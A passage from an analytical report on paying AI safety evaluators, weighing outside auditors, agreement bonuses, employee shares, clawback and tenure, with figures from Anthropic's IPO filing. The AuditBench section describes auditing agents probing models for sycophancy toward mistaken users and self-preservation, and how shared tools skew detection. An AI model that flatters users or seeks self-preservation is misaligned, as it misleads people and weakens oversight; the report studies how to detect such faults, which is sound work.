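Outside evaluators seem to offer a more independent check. Labs will soon have more of them because the White House Accord calls for outside auditors or evaluators. They can also test the withheld model itself, whereas a rival's release is evidence about a different model. Whether their agreement with the lab's own evaluator means anything depends on R, the chance that they catch a mistake.

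If outsiders use some of the same methods as the lab, they will repeat some of its mistakes, which reduces R. Suppose outsiders with entirely different methods would keep 95 percent of correct reports and fix 70 percent of mistaken ones. The table shows how large the bonus for agreement would have to be, when some methods are shared, to make the $10,000 month of work worthwhile.

| Share of mistakes repeated because of shared methods | R | S + R − 1 | Bonus needed |
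|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.65 | $51,000 |
| Half | 0.35 | 0.30 | $111,000 |
| Four-fifths | 0.14 | 0.09 | $370,000 |

Because the outsiders will repeat correct findings too, shared methods may also raise S, but by at most 0.05 here. The lab would see the two teams agree more often and might conclude that its evaluators had improved.

AuditBench shows how a shared tool can produce shared mistakes. One tool it gave an agent was a set of transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor that tries many scenarios on a model. With the transcripts, the agent caught models giving in to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without them, but it found an excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the models about a third as often, and half of these agents used those questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation.

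Another tool altered the models' internal activity to make their answers more honest. The altered models' answers often described faults the models did not have, and the agent's success rate fell from 35.5 to 22.3 percent. Two human evaluators who relied on that tool could easily report the same nonexistent fault and take each other's report as confirmation.

This is evidence about AI agents, and people may use such tools more sceptically. But outsiders who depend on the lab for access may have to use the tools it provides, and evaluators at different organisations read the same papers and run the same public tests. An evaluator paid for agreeing with the outsiders could run the outsiders' published tests first and recommend whatever those showed. The lab would learn more if the outsiders chose their own methods and neither team saw the other's results until both had reported.

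Outside evaluators measure much the same things as the lab's own staff, namely the model's abilities and its behaviour under test. They may be better placed to disagree, since their careers depend less on the lab. But if neither team can estimate how many criminals would use a model and what would happen if they did, agreement between them can't stand in for the missing outcome.

### Paying evaluators to agree with each other

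The cheapest scheme would have two evaluators test each system separately and pay both if they reach the same recommendation. It needs neither a known correct answer nor a third team. But the evaluators can easily cheat by always writing "do not release", which makes them agree every time without running the tests. Two careful evaluators who are each right 80 percent of the time, and make independent mistakes, would agree in only 68 percent of cases.

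Two evaluators can agree without conspiring. If everyone at the lab knows that cautious recommendations are the norm, each can guess what the other will write. Agreement is informative in Ye's model because the reviewers want to reach the right answer and have no stake in the first analyst's bonus. A lab that wanted to use agreement as a measure would therefore have to pay the second evaluator on some other basis, such as finding planted flaws. It would also have to keep the two from knowing who was checking whom, which may be difficult in a small team of specialists who talk regularly.

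## Does the contract suit a lab that wants to release and evaluators who hold its shares?

So far, this report has considered a client who wants the truth and an adviser who wants only money. In Keppo and Li's model, the fund seeks the highest return after paying the adviser, who "derives no intrinsic utility from information acquisition". An AI lab, by contrast, makes money by releasing models. Its evaluators may hold valuable shares in it, and many of them took the job because they worry about AI's dangers.

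### A lab that gains from releasing

A lab keeps the revenue from a release but shares the damage with everyone else, whereas a fund bears the whole loss from a bad investment. Suppose any release earns the lab a profit of 0.4 and an unsafe one also does damage of 0.8. The world then gains 0.4 from a safe release and loses 0.4 from an unsafe one, as in the running example.

A lab that bears all of the damage gains nothing on average by releasing everything. If it bears 80 percent, it loses only 0.24 on an unsafe release and earns 0.08 on average by releasing everything. With an evaluator who investigates until certain, the lab releases only the safe half and earns 0.2 before paying the evaluator, whatever its share of the damage. The table gives its profit after that payment.

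| Share of damage the lab bears | No evaluator, release everything | Evaluator, declined outcomes visible | Evaluator, declined outcomes hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 80% | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

If the lab can see how declined systems would have turned out, it stops buying advice once it bears less than three-quarters of the damage. If it can't, the advice costs more, so it stops once it bears less than seven-eighths. In that case, a lab that bears between half and seven-eighths of the damage would hold back a system it knew to be unsafe, but would rather not pay to find out whether a system is unsafe.

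How much of the damage a real lab bears depends on its size. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at the price of its November share sale, so it could pay for most accidents that a court traced to its models, but not the worst ones. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus has little on the risks to people other than investors, and wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus.

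A lab can also choose to take into account harm that it would never have to pay for. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects. Anthropic told Mills in November that it had delayed training a recent model for security reasons. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch.

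There is evidence on the other side too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing plays down how much the company would pay for safety, and notes that Anthropic would take most of its proposed steps to slow development only if the whole industry did. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, points to the company's admission that model capabilities may advance faster than it can develop matching safety measures. Employees of frontier labs told Mills for the November article that they fear executives will choose profits over safety.

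A lab might still commission evaluations it did not want, to satisfy a regulator or the White House Accord. It could then get the answer it preferred without pressuring the evaluators, by paying them too little for recommending against release. In the venture capital example, cutting the decline fee from 0.10 to 0.05 made the adviser recommend everything. An auditor could learn a lot about how seriously a lab took its evaluations from the fee it paid for a recommendation against release.

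### Who decides that a "no" was right?

Keppo and Li's fund sets the payments in writing in advance and then pays them. At a lab, the leaders who owe the bonus for a correct "no" would usually also judge whether the "no" was correct. They would save money by concluding that the withheld model would have been safe to release. They might also err in the evaluator's favour, because they would want to believe they had a good reason for giving up months of revenue.

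In the three-return example, suppose an evaluator trusts the lab to pay for good releases but expects it to pay only some of the decline bonuses it owes. If the expected share is below about 66 percent, the evaluator's best choice is to skip the tests and recommend every release, even before the lab has failed to pay any bonus.

The flat decline fee looks better in this light because the lab pays it at once and nobody has to judge anything. The fee raised the calculated average pay from 0.10 to 0.15, but an evaluator who doubts the lab's word may work under the contract with the fee and not under the one without it.

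A lab could keep the outcome-based bonus but give up its own interest in the verdict by putting the full bonus into a separate account at the start and sending whatever the evaluator failed to earn to charity. Anthropic already gives on this scale by matching donations, which led to $2.0 billion of charges in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Someone outside the leadership would still have to give the verdict. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could do this, because the filing describes them as financially disinterested, but they would need their own technical staff.

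A stock market listing may make some promises easier to believe, because investors can sue a company over a misleading prospectus. The company doesn't have that reason to be candid when it settles an employee's bonus in private. In its amended filing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own safety policy's definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI. Rijo notes that meeting this definition could trigger extra safety rules.

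### What safety staff earn

Labs do not publish what they pay their evaluators, but one job advertisement gives some idea. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised a salary of $555,000 plus equity for a Head of Preparedness to lead its work on catastrophic risks. That is a senior post, and the advertisement did not state the size of the equity grant.

Anthropic's listing documents cover its staff as a whole. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that employees held about 1.8 billion stock options, which let them buy shares at an average of $2.91 each, and more than 1.1 billion other share awards. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) estimates that these holdings were worth $232 billion at the public offering price of $83 a share, or about $44 million for each of 5,300 employees. The average is misleading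 because at least 400 early hires have $100 million or more. A recently hired evaluator probably has far less than $44 million, and one who joined in the first years may have much more.

Even a tenth of the average would be large beside any bonus in the earlier examples, apart from those for rare disasters.

### Which way the shares push

Shares resemble Keppo and Li's linear contract: both pay a fixed fraction of the result, whatever the adviser recommended. In the venture capital example, the linear contract bought less accuracy than the threshold contract for nearly the same money. But the adviser in that example had a twelfth of a single project, while the average Anthropic employee has about one 34,000th of a very big company.

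Suppose releasing a new model adds 2 percent to the company's value, and an unsafe model has a 5 percent chance of causing an incident that cuts that value by 20 percent. An evaluator with $44 million of shares gains $880,000 from the release and, if the model is unsafe, loses an average of $440,000. They therefore gain $440,000 on average by recommending a model they know to be unsafe.

With one unit equal to $1 million, the running example had a decline fee of $100,000 and a release bonus of $333,000. The fee must now be at least $473,000 to make up for the $440,000 and cover twice the cost of the effort, since the evaluator collects the fee only half the time. The lab can drop the release bonus, because the evaluator's stake in avoiding an incident is already more than enough reason to investigate. Average pay rises from $150,000 to about $237,000, on top of the shares.

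So shares can motivate evaluators to make the effort, but they also create a bias towards release that the lab has to cancel. An incident lowers the share price by what it costs the company, not by what it costs a hospital, so an evaluator with shares overlooks the same harm as a lab that bears only part of the damage.

The calculation assumes that the evaluator's advice determines whether the system is released. If thirty people work on an evaluation and their leaders may overrule them, each has less influence, so both the bias and the motive to work shrink. Suppose a month of testing by one person lowered the chance of a 20 percent fall in the share price by a tenth of a percentage point. That would reduce the expected loss of someone with $44 million of shares by $8,800, which is less than the $10,000 that a month's effort cost in the first example.

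Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity, according to Fore. Giving the money away does not remove the financial interest, because a founder or employee who plans to fund malaria nets will also want the shares to be worth more.

Anthropic seems to treat a financial interest in the company as a problem for some people but not for others. It bars outside reviewers of its Risk Reports from having one, and it chose trustees without one, but it has not published any such restriction on its own evaluators. Employees will also receive a special class of shares that gives them votes on a few matters but no money. Founders and employees have a great deal of money at stake, and Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting them together overrule the trust.

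### Shares as a bond

There is a good argument for letting evaluators own shares, because limited liability prevents the lab from fining them for bad advice. When incidents were rare and declined systems were not observed, advice cost $2.9 million per evaluation. It would have cost $50,000 if the lab could have fined the evaluator $2.85 million after an incident. An employee with $44 million of shares loses as much as that fine if the share price falls by 6.5 percent. The shares then act as a bond that the evaluator forfeits if the advice turns out badly, so the lab doesn't have to promise an enormous bonus.

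Anthropic's older options serve this purpose nearly as well as shares. When an option to buy at $2.91 is worth $80, a 20 percent fall in the share price cuts its value by about 21 percent. But a new employee whose options have an exercise price close to today's share price has a lot to gain from a rise and much less to lose from a fall.

The share price also rises after a successful release, which limits when the bond works. With a fall of 6.5 percent after an incident, the bond works in that example only if a successful release raises the price by between 0.11 and 0.26 percent. Below that range, the evaluator gains too little from a safe release to make testing worthwhile. Above it, the evaluator gains most by skipping the tests and recommending every release, and above about 0.34 percent, even an evaluator who knows that a system is unsafe gains by recommending it. A rise of 0.26 percent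 on $1.5 trillion is about $4 billion, and investors may well expect a major new model to add more than that. As a rule of thumb, if an unsafe release has a one-in-twenty chance of causing an incident, the fall must be at least nineteen times the rise to deter an evaluator who knows that the system is unsafe.

Employees can also sell the shares that serve as their bond. Fore reports that Anthropic's staff, apart from the founders, could sell 10 percent of their stock on the first trading day and may sell another 35 percent after the company announces its results for 2026. After selling all of that, an employee would lose $2.85 million only if the share price fell by nearly 12 percent.

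The bond also penalizes evaluators regardless of what they recommended. After an incident, an evaluator who argued against the release loses as much per share as one who supported it. Both also have a reason to keep the incident quiet, because the share price responds to news of harm rather than to the harm itself.

### Evaluators who care about the answer

An evaluator with a conscience costs less to employ than Keppo and Li's adviser. In the running example, someone who valued being right at $67,000 would investigate until certain on a plain salary. Someone who valued it half as much would stop at an accuracy of 75 percent. The lab could get the remaining effort from this second evaluator with a flat decline fee of $33,000 and a release bonus of $167,000, and average pay would be $67,000 instead of $150,000. Conscience is especially useful here because it motivates the evaluator even when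 nobody will ever see the outcome.

Fore writes that Anthropic has tried to favour applicants who care more about the work than the money. Wealth has also not stopped people at the leading labs from speaking out. Employees voiced their fears in Mills's November article, which came out five days after Anthropic's listing, but they did so anonymously, which suggests that they saw some risk to their careers.

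Ambition can make an evaluator more careful or less. Cole and colleagues thought that concern for reputation kept their loan officers reading files even when a bonus rewarded them for approving every application. An evaluator's reputation depends partly on leaders who want to launch a product and partly on other specialists who will remember a careless test. Which group matters more probably depends on how easily the evaluator could find another job.

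Paying people for something they already do out of conviction can make them do less of it. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini showed this in 2000 with Israeli school pupils who collected for charity door to door. Pupils who received 1 percent of what they collected raised less than pupils who received nothing. Pupils who received 10 percent raised more than those who received 1 percent, but no more than the unpaid pupils. A token bonus for "do not release" might similarly lead evaluators to see that recommendation as a way to earn a small fee rather than a matter of conscience.

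School pupils are a weak guide to how professionals behave, though. The loan officers and Gujarat's auditors already worked for pay, and neither group seems to have become less careful when more money depended on the result. The danger is probably greatest when the bonus is small and the evaluators see the job as a duty.

Choosing the right person can even replace payment by results. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) models an employer and an expert who both want the right decision but start with different beliefs. Only the expert bears the cost of learning, and an expert who is less sure of the answer has more reason to investigate. In the simplest version, where a right decision is worth 1 to the expert, one who is already 90 percent sure would give up at most 0.1 to learn the answer, while one who is evenly split would give up 0.5.

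Too much doubt does harm when the expert can choose what to investigate, because the expert's starting belief then influences the advice. The best expert leans the same way as the employer, but less strongly. With two states and two equally valuable right decisions, the expert's odds should be the square root of the employer's. Leaders who think a model is 90 percent likely to be safe (odds of nine to one) should pick an evaluator who puts the odds at three to one, or 75 percent. An evaluator who is certain that every frontier model is dangerous would be as useless as one who is certain that none is, since neither thinks there is anything to learn.

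Ilinov and colleagues prove that, in their setting, payments based on outcomes cannot improve on this choice. The choice costs the employer nothing and needs no evidence about declined options. But it works only for an employer who wants the truth, because a lab that wanted to release could use the same freedom to appoint an optimistic evaluator.

### Too little checking, even when it is cheap

Relying on conscience or bonuses assumes that people know how much checking is worth their while. Coffman, Kostyshak and Saygin (2025) give some reason to doubt this in *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions*. They asked people recruited online to judge whether candidates had scored above or below a bar on a short maths and science test, with a bonus for a correct judgement. These evaluators knew what share of the men and of the women in the pool had scored above the bar, and they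 could buy up to five imperfect clues about the individual candidate for 5 cents each.

Someone who weighed the costs and benefits correctly would always have bought at least three clues. The evaluators bought a median of two, and in nearly a quarter of cases they bought none. They misjudged 25 percent of candidates, while another group, which had to look at all five clues, misjudged 16 percent.

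Evaluators tended to exaggerate the difference between men and women when one group in the pool had done better. Those who bought no clues had started with the most distorted impressions, so they needed the clues most. Similarly, a safety evaluator who is too impressed by how well a model's predecessor behaved may also stop testing the new model early.

The participants were doing a brief online task for small sums, and specialists with months of experience may judge better. Still, the experiment suggests that a bonus just large enough for a perfectly calculating evaluator will be too small for a real one. A lab could raise the bonus, but requiring a minimum set of tests would be simpler, as Coffman and colleagues in effect did with their second group.

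### Should control staff have bonuses at all?

Bank regulators worry less that risk officers will be lazy than that they will give in to the traders they are supposed to restrain. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, wrote in 2013 that a sound risk culture discourages "unrestrained profit maximisation" without due regard to risks. Under its pay principles, which date from 2009, banks should give risk-control staff independence, authority, and pay that doesn't depend on the business areas they oversee.

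The principles allow a risk officer to earn a bonus for good work, as long as it does not come from the profits of the trading desk under review. An accuracy bonus based on back-checks would meet that condition.

Shares are harder to classify. A bank has many businesses, and one desk's profits barely move its share price, so a risk officer can own some of the bank's shares and stay fairly detached. A lab such as Anthropic has essentially one business. Cameron calls Anthropic one of the few "pure-play" AI companies. Its evaluators oversee the product on which nearly all of its value depends, so giving them shares comes close to paying a risk officer from the profits of the desk they oversee.

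Auditors have the same concern about their own profession. In a 2001 experiment by DeZoort, Houston and Peters, external auditors trusted a company's internal auditors less when the internal auditors could earn incentive pay. This is evidence of how outsiders regard such pay and doesn't establish that the internal auditors' work was any worse, but a lab also needs outsiders to believe its evaluations.

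The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI also touches on pay. Measure 8.3 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) promotes a healthy risk culture. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, one of the code's examples is to give staff incentives and independence that discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessments. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may follow the code or show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's power to enforce the Act's rules for these models began on 2 August 2026.

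The code mentions incentives and independence together, so a lab could cite it to support an accuracy bonus or a fixed salary, but would struggle to use it to justify $44 million in shares.

The disagreement with contract theory is about whether effort or honesty is scarcer. A fixed salary gives the evaluator no reason to work or to lie. Any payment that depends on the recommendation tempts the evaluator somewhat to shade it, and the lab has to balance the amounts correctly to remove that temptation. When incidents were rare, there was almost no margin for error in setting those amounts, so a lab that can't be that exact is safer with a salary. Gujarat's reformers also put independence first, and added the accuracy bonus only a year later.

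### Four ways to pay an evaluator

| Arrangement | Effort | Honesty | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pay with protected tenure | Rests on conscience and required tests | No financial reason to shade the advice | Strong, if leaders can't dismiss or sideline the evaluator |
| Shares | Some, if the evaluator expects to affect the decision | Tilts towards "release" | Weak, because the evaluator shares the lab's interest |
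| Deferred pay with clawback | Good for common faults, poor for rare ones | Tilts towards "do not release" | Depends on who can cancel the pay |
| Bonuses tied to proxies | Good for whatever the proxy measures | Good if the lab balances the bonuses for each recommendation | Good if outsiders run the checks |

Under the third arrangement, the lab holds back part of the evaluator's pay for some years and cancels it if a release goes wrong. This lets the lab fine the evaluator without breaching limited liability, but the fine is small. Suppose the lab holds back $300,000, and an unsafe release is ten times as likely as a safe one to cause an incident. Even with a well-chosen bonus for clean releases, the evaluator will investigate until certain only if at least 36 percent of unsafe releases cause an incident. If 5 percent do, the lab has to hold back $2.85 million. Clawback would suit a fault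 like GPT-4o's flattery, which became apparent within days, much better than one like help with a pathogen.

Clawback also punishes only mistaken releases, since a wrongly withheld model never causes an incident. It therefore pushes evaluators towards "no", while their shares push them towards "yes". There is no reason to expect these incentives to cancel out, because the first depends on the evaluator's deferred salary and the second on the stock market.

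Protected tenure has the opposite weakness. It lets an evaluator deliver an unwelcome memo, but it also protects one who has stopped trying. A lab would need to choose evaluators carefully before granting them tenure, and the loan officers' uneven effort suggests that this care is worthwhile.

A lab could combine these arrangements by paying a good fixed salary, protecting its evaluators from dismissal by the people who launch products, requiring a minimum set of tests, and adding a modest bonus for finding planted flaws. An outside body could run the bonus scheme so that the lab's leaders never judge the results. The bonus would reward skill and effort without depending on whether the evaluator recommends releasing a real model.

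Evaluators would still hold shares in the lab. The lab could exchange these for a diversified fund of equal value when evaluators join the team. For thirty people with average holdings at Anthropic, the exchange would cover about $1.3 billion in shares, less than a tenth of a percent of the company. It would remove the bias that the shares create, but also the bond they provide, and evaluators would give up future gains that their colleagues keep. Someone who expects the company to grow tenfold would want a lot of compensation for that, or would ask to work on another team.
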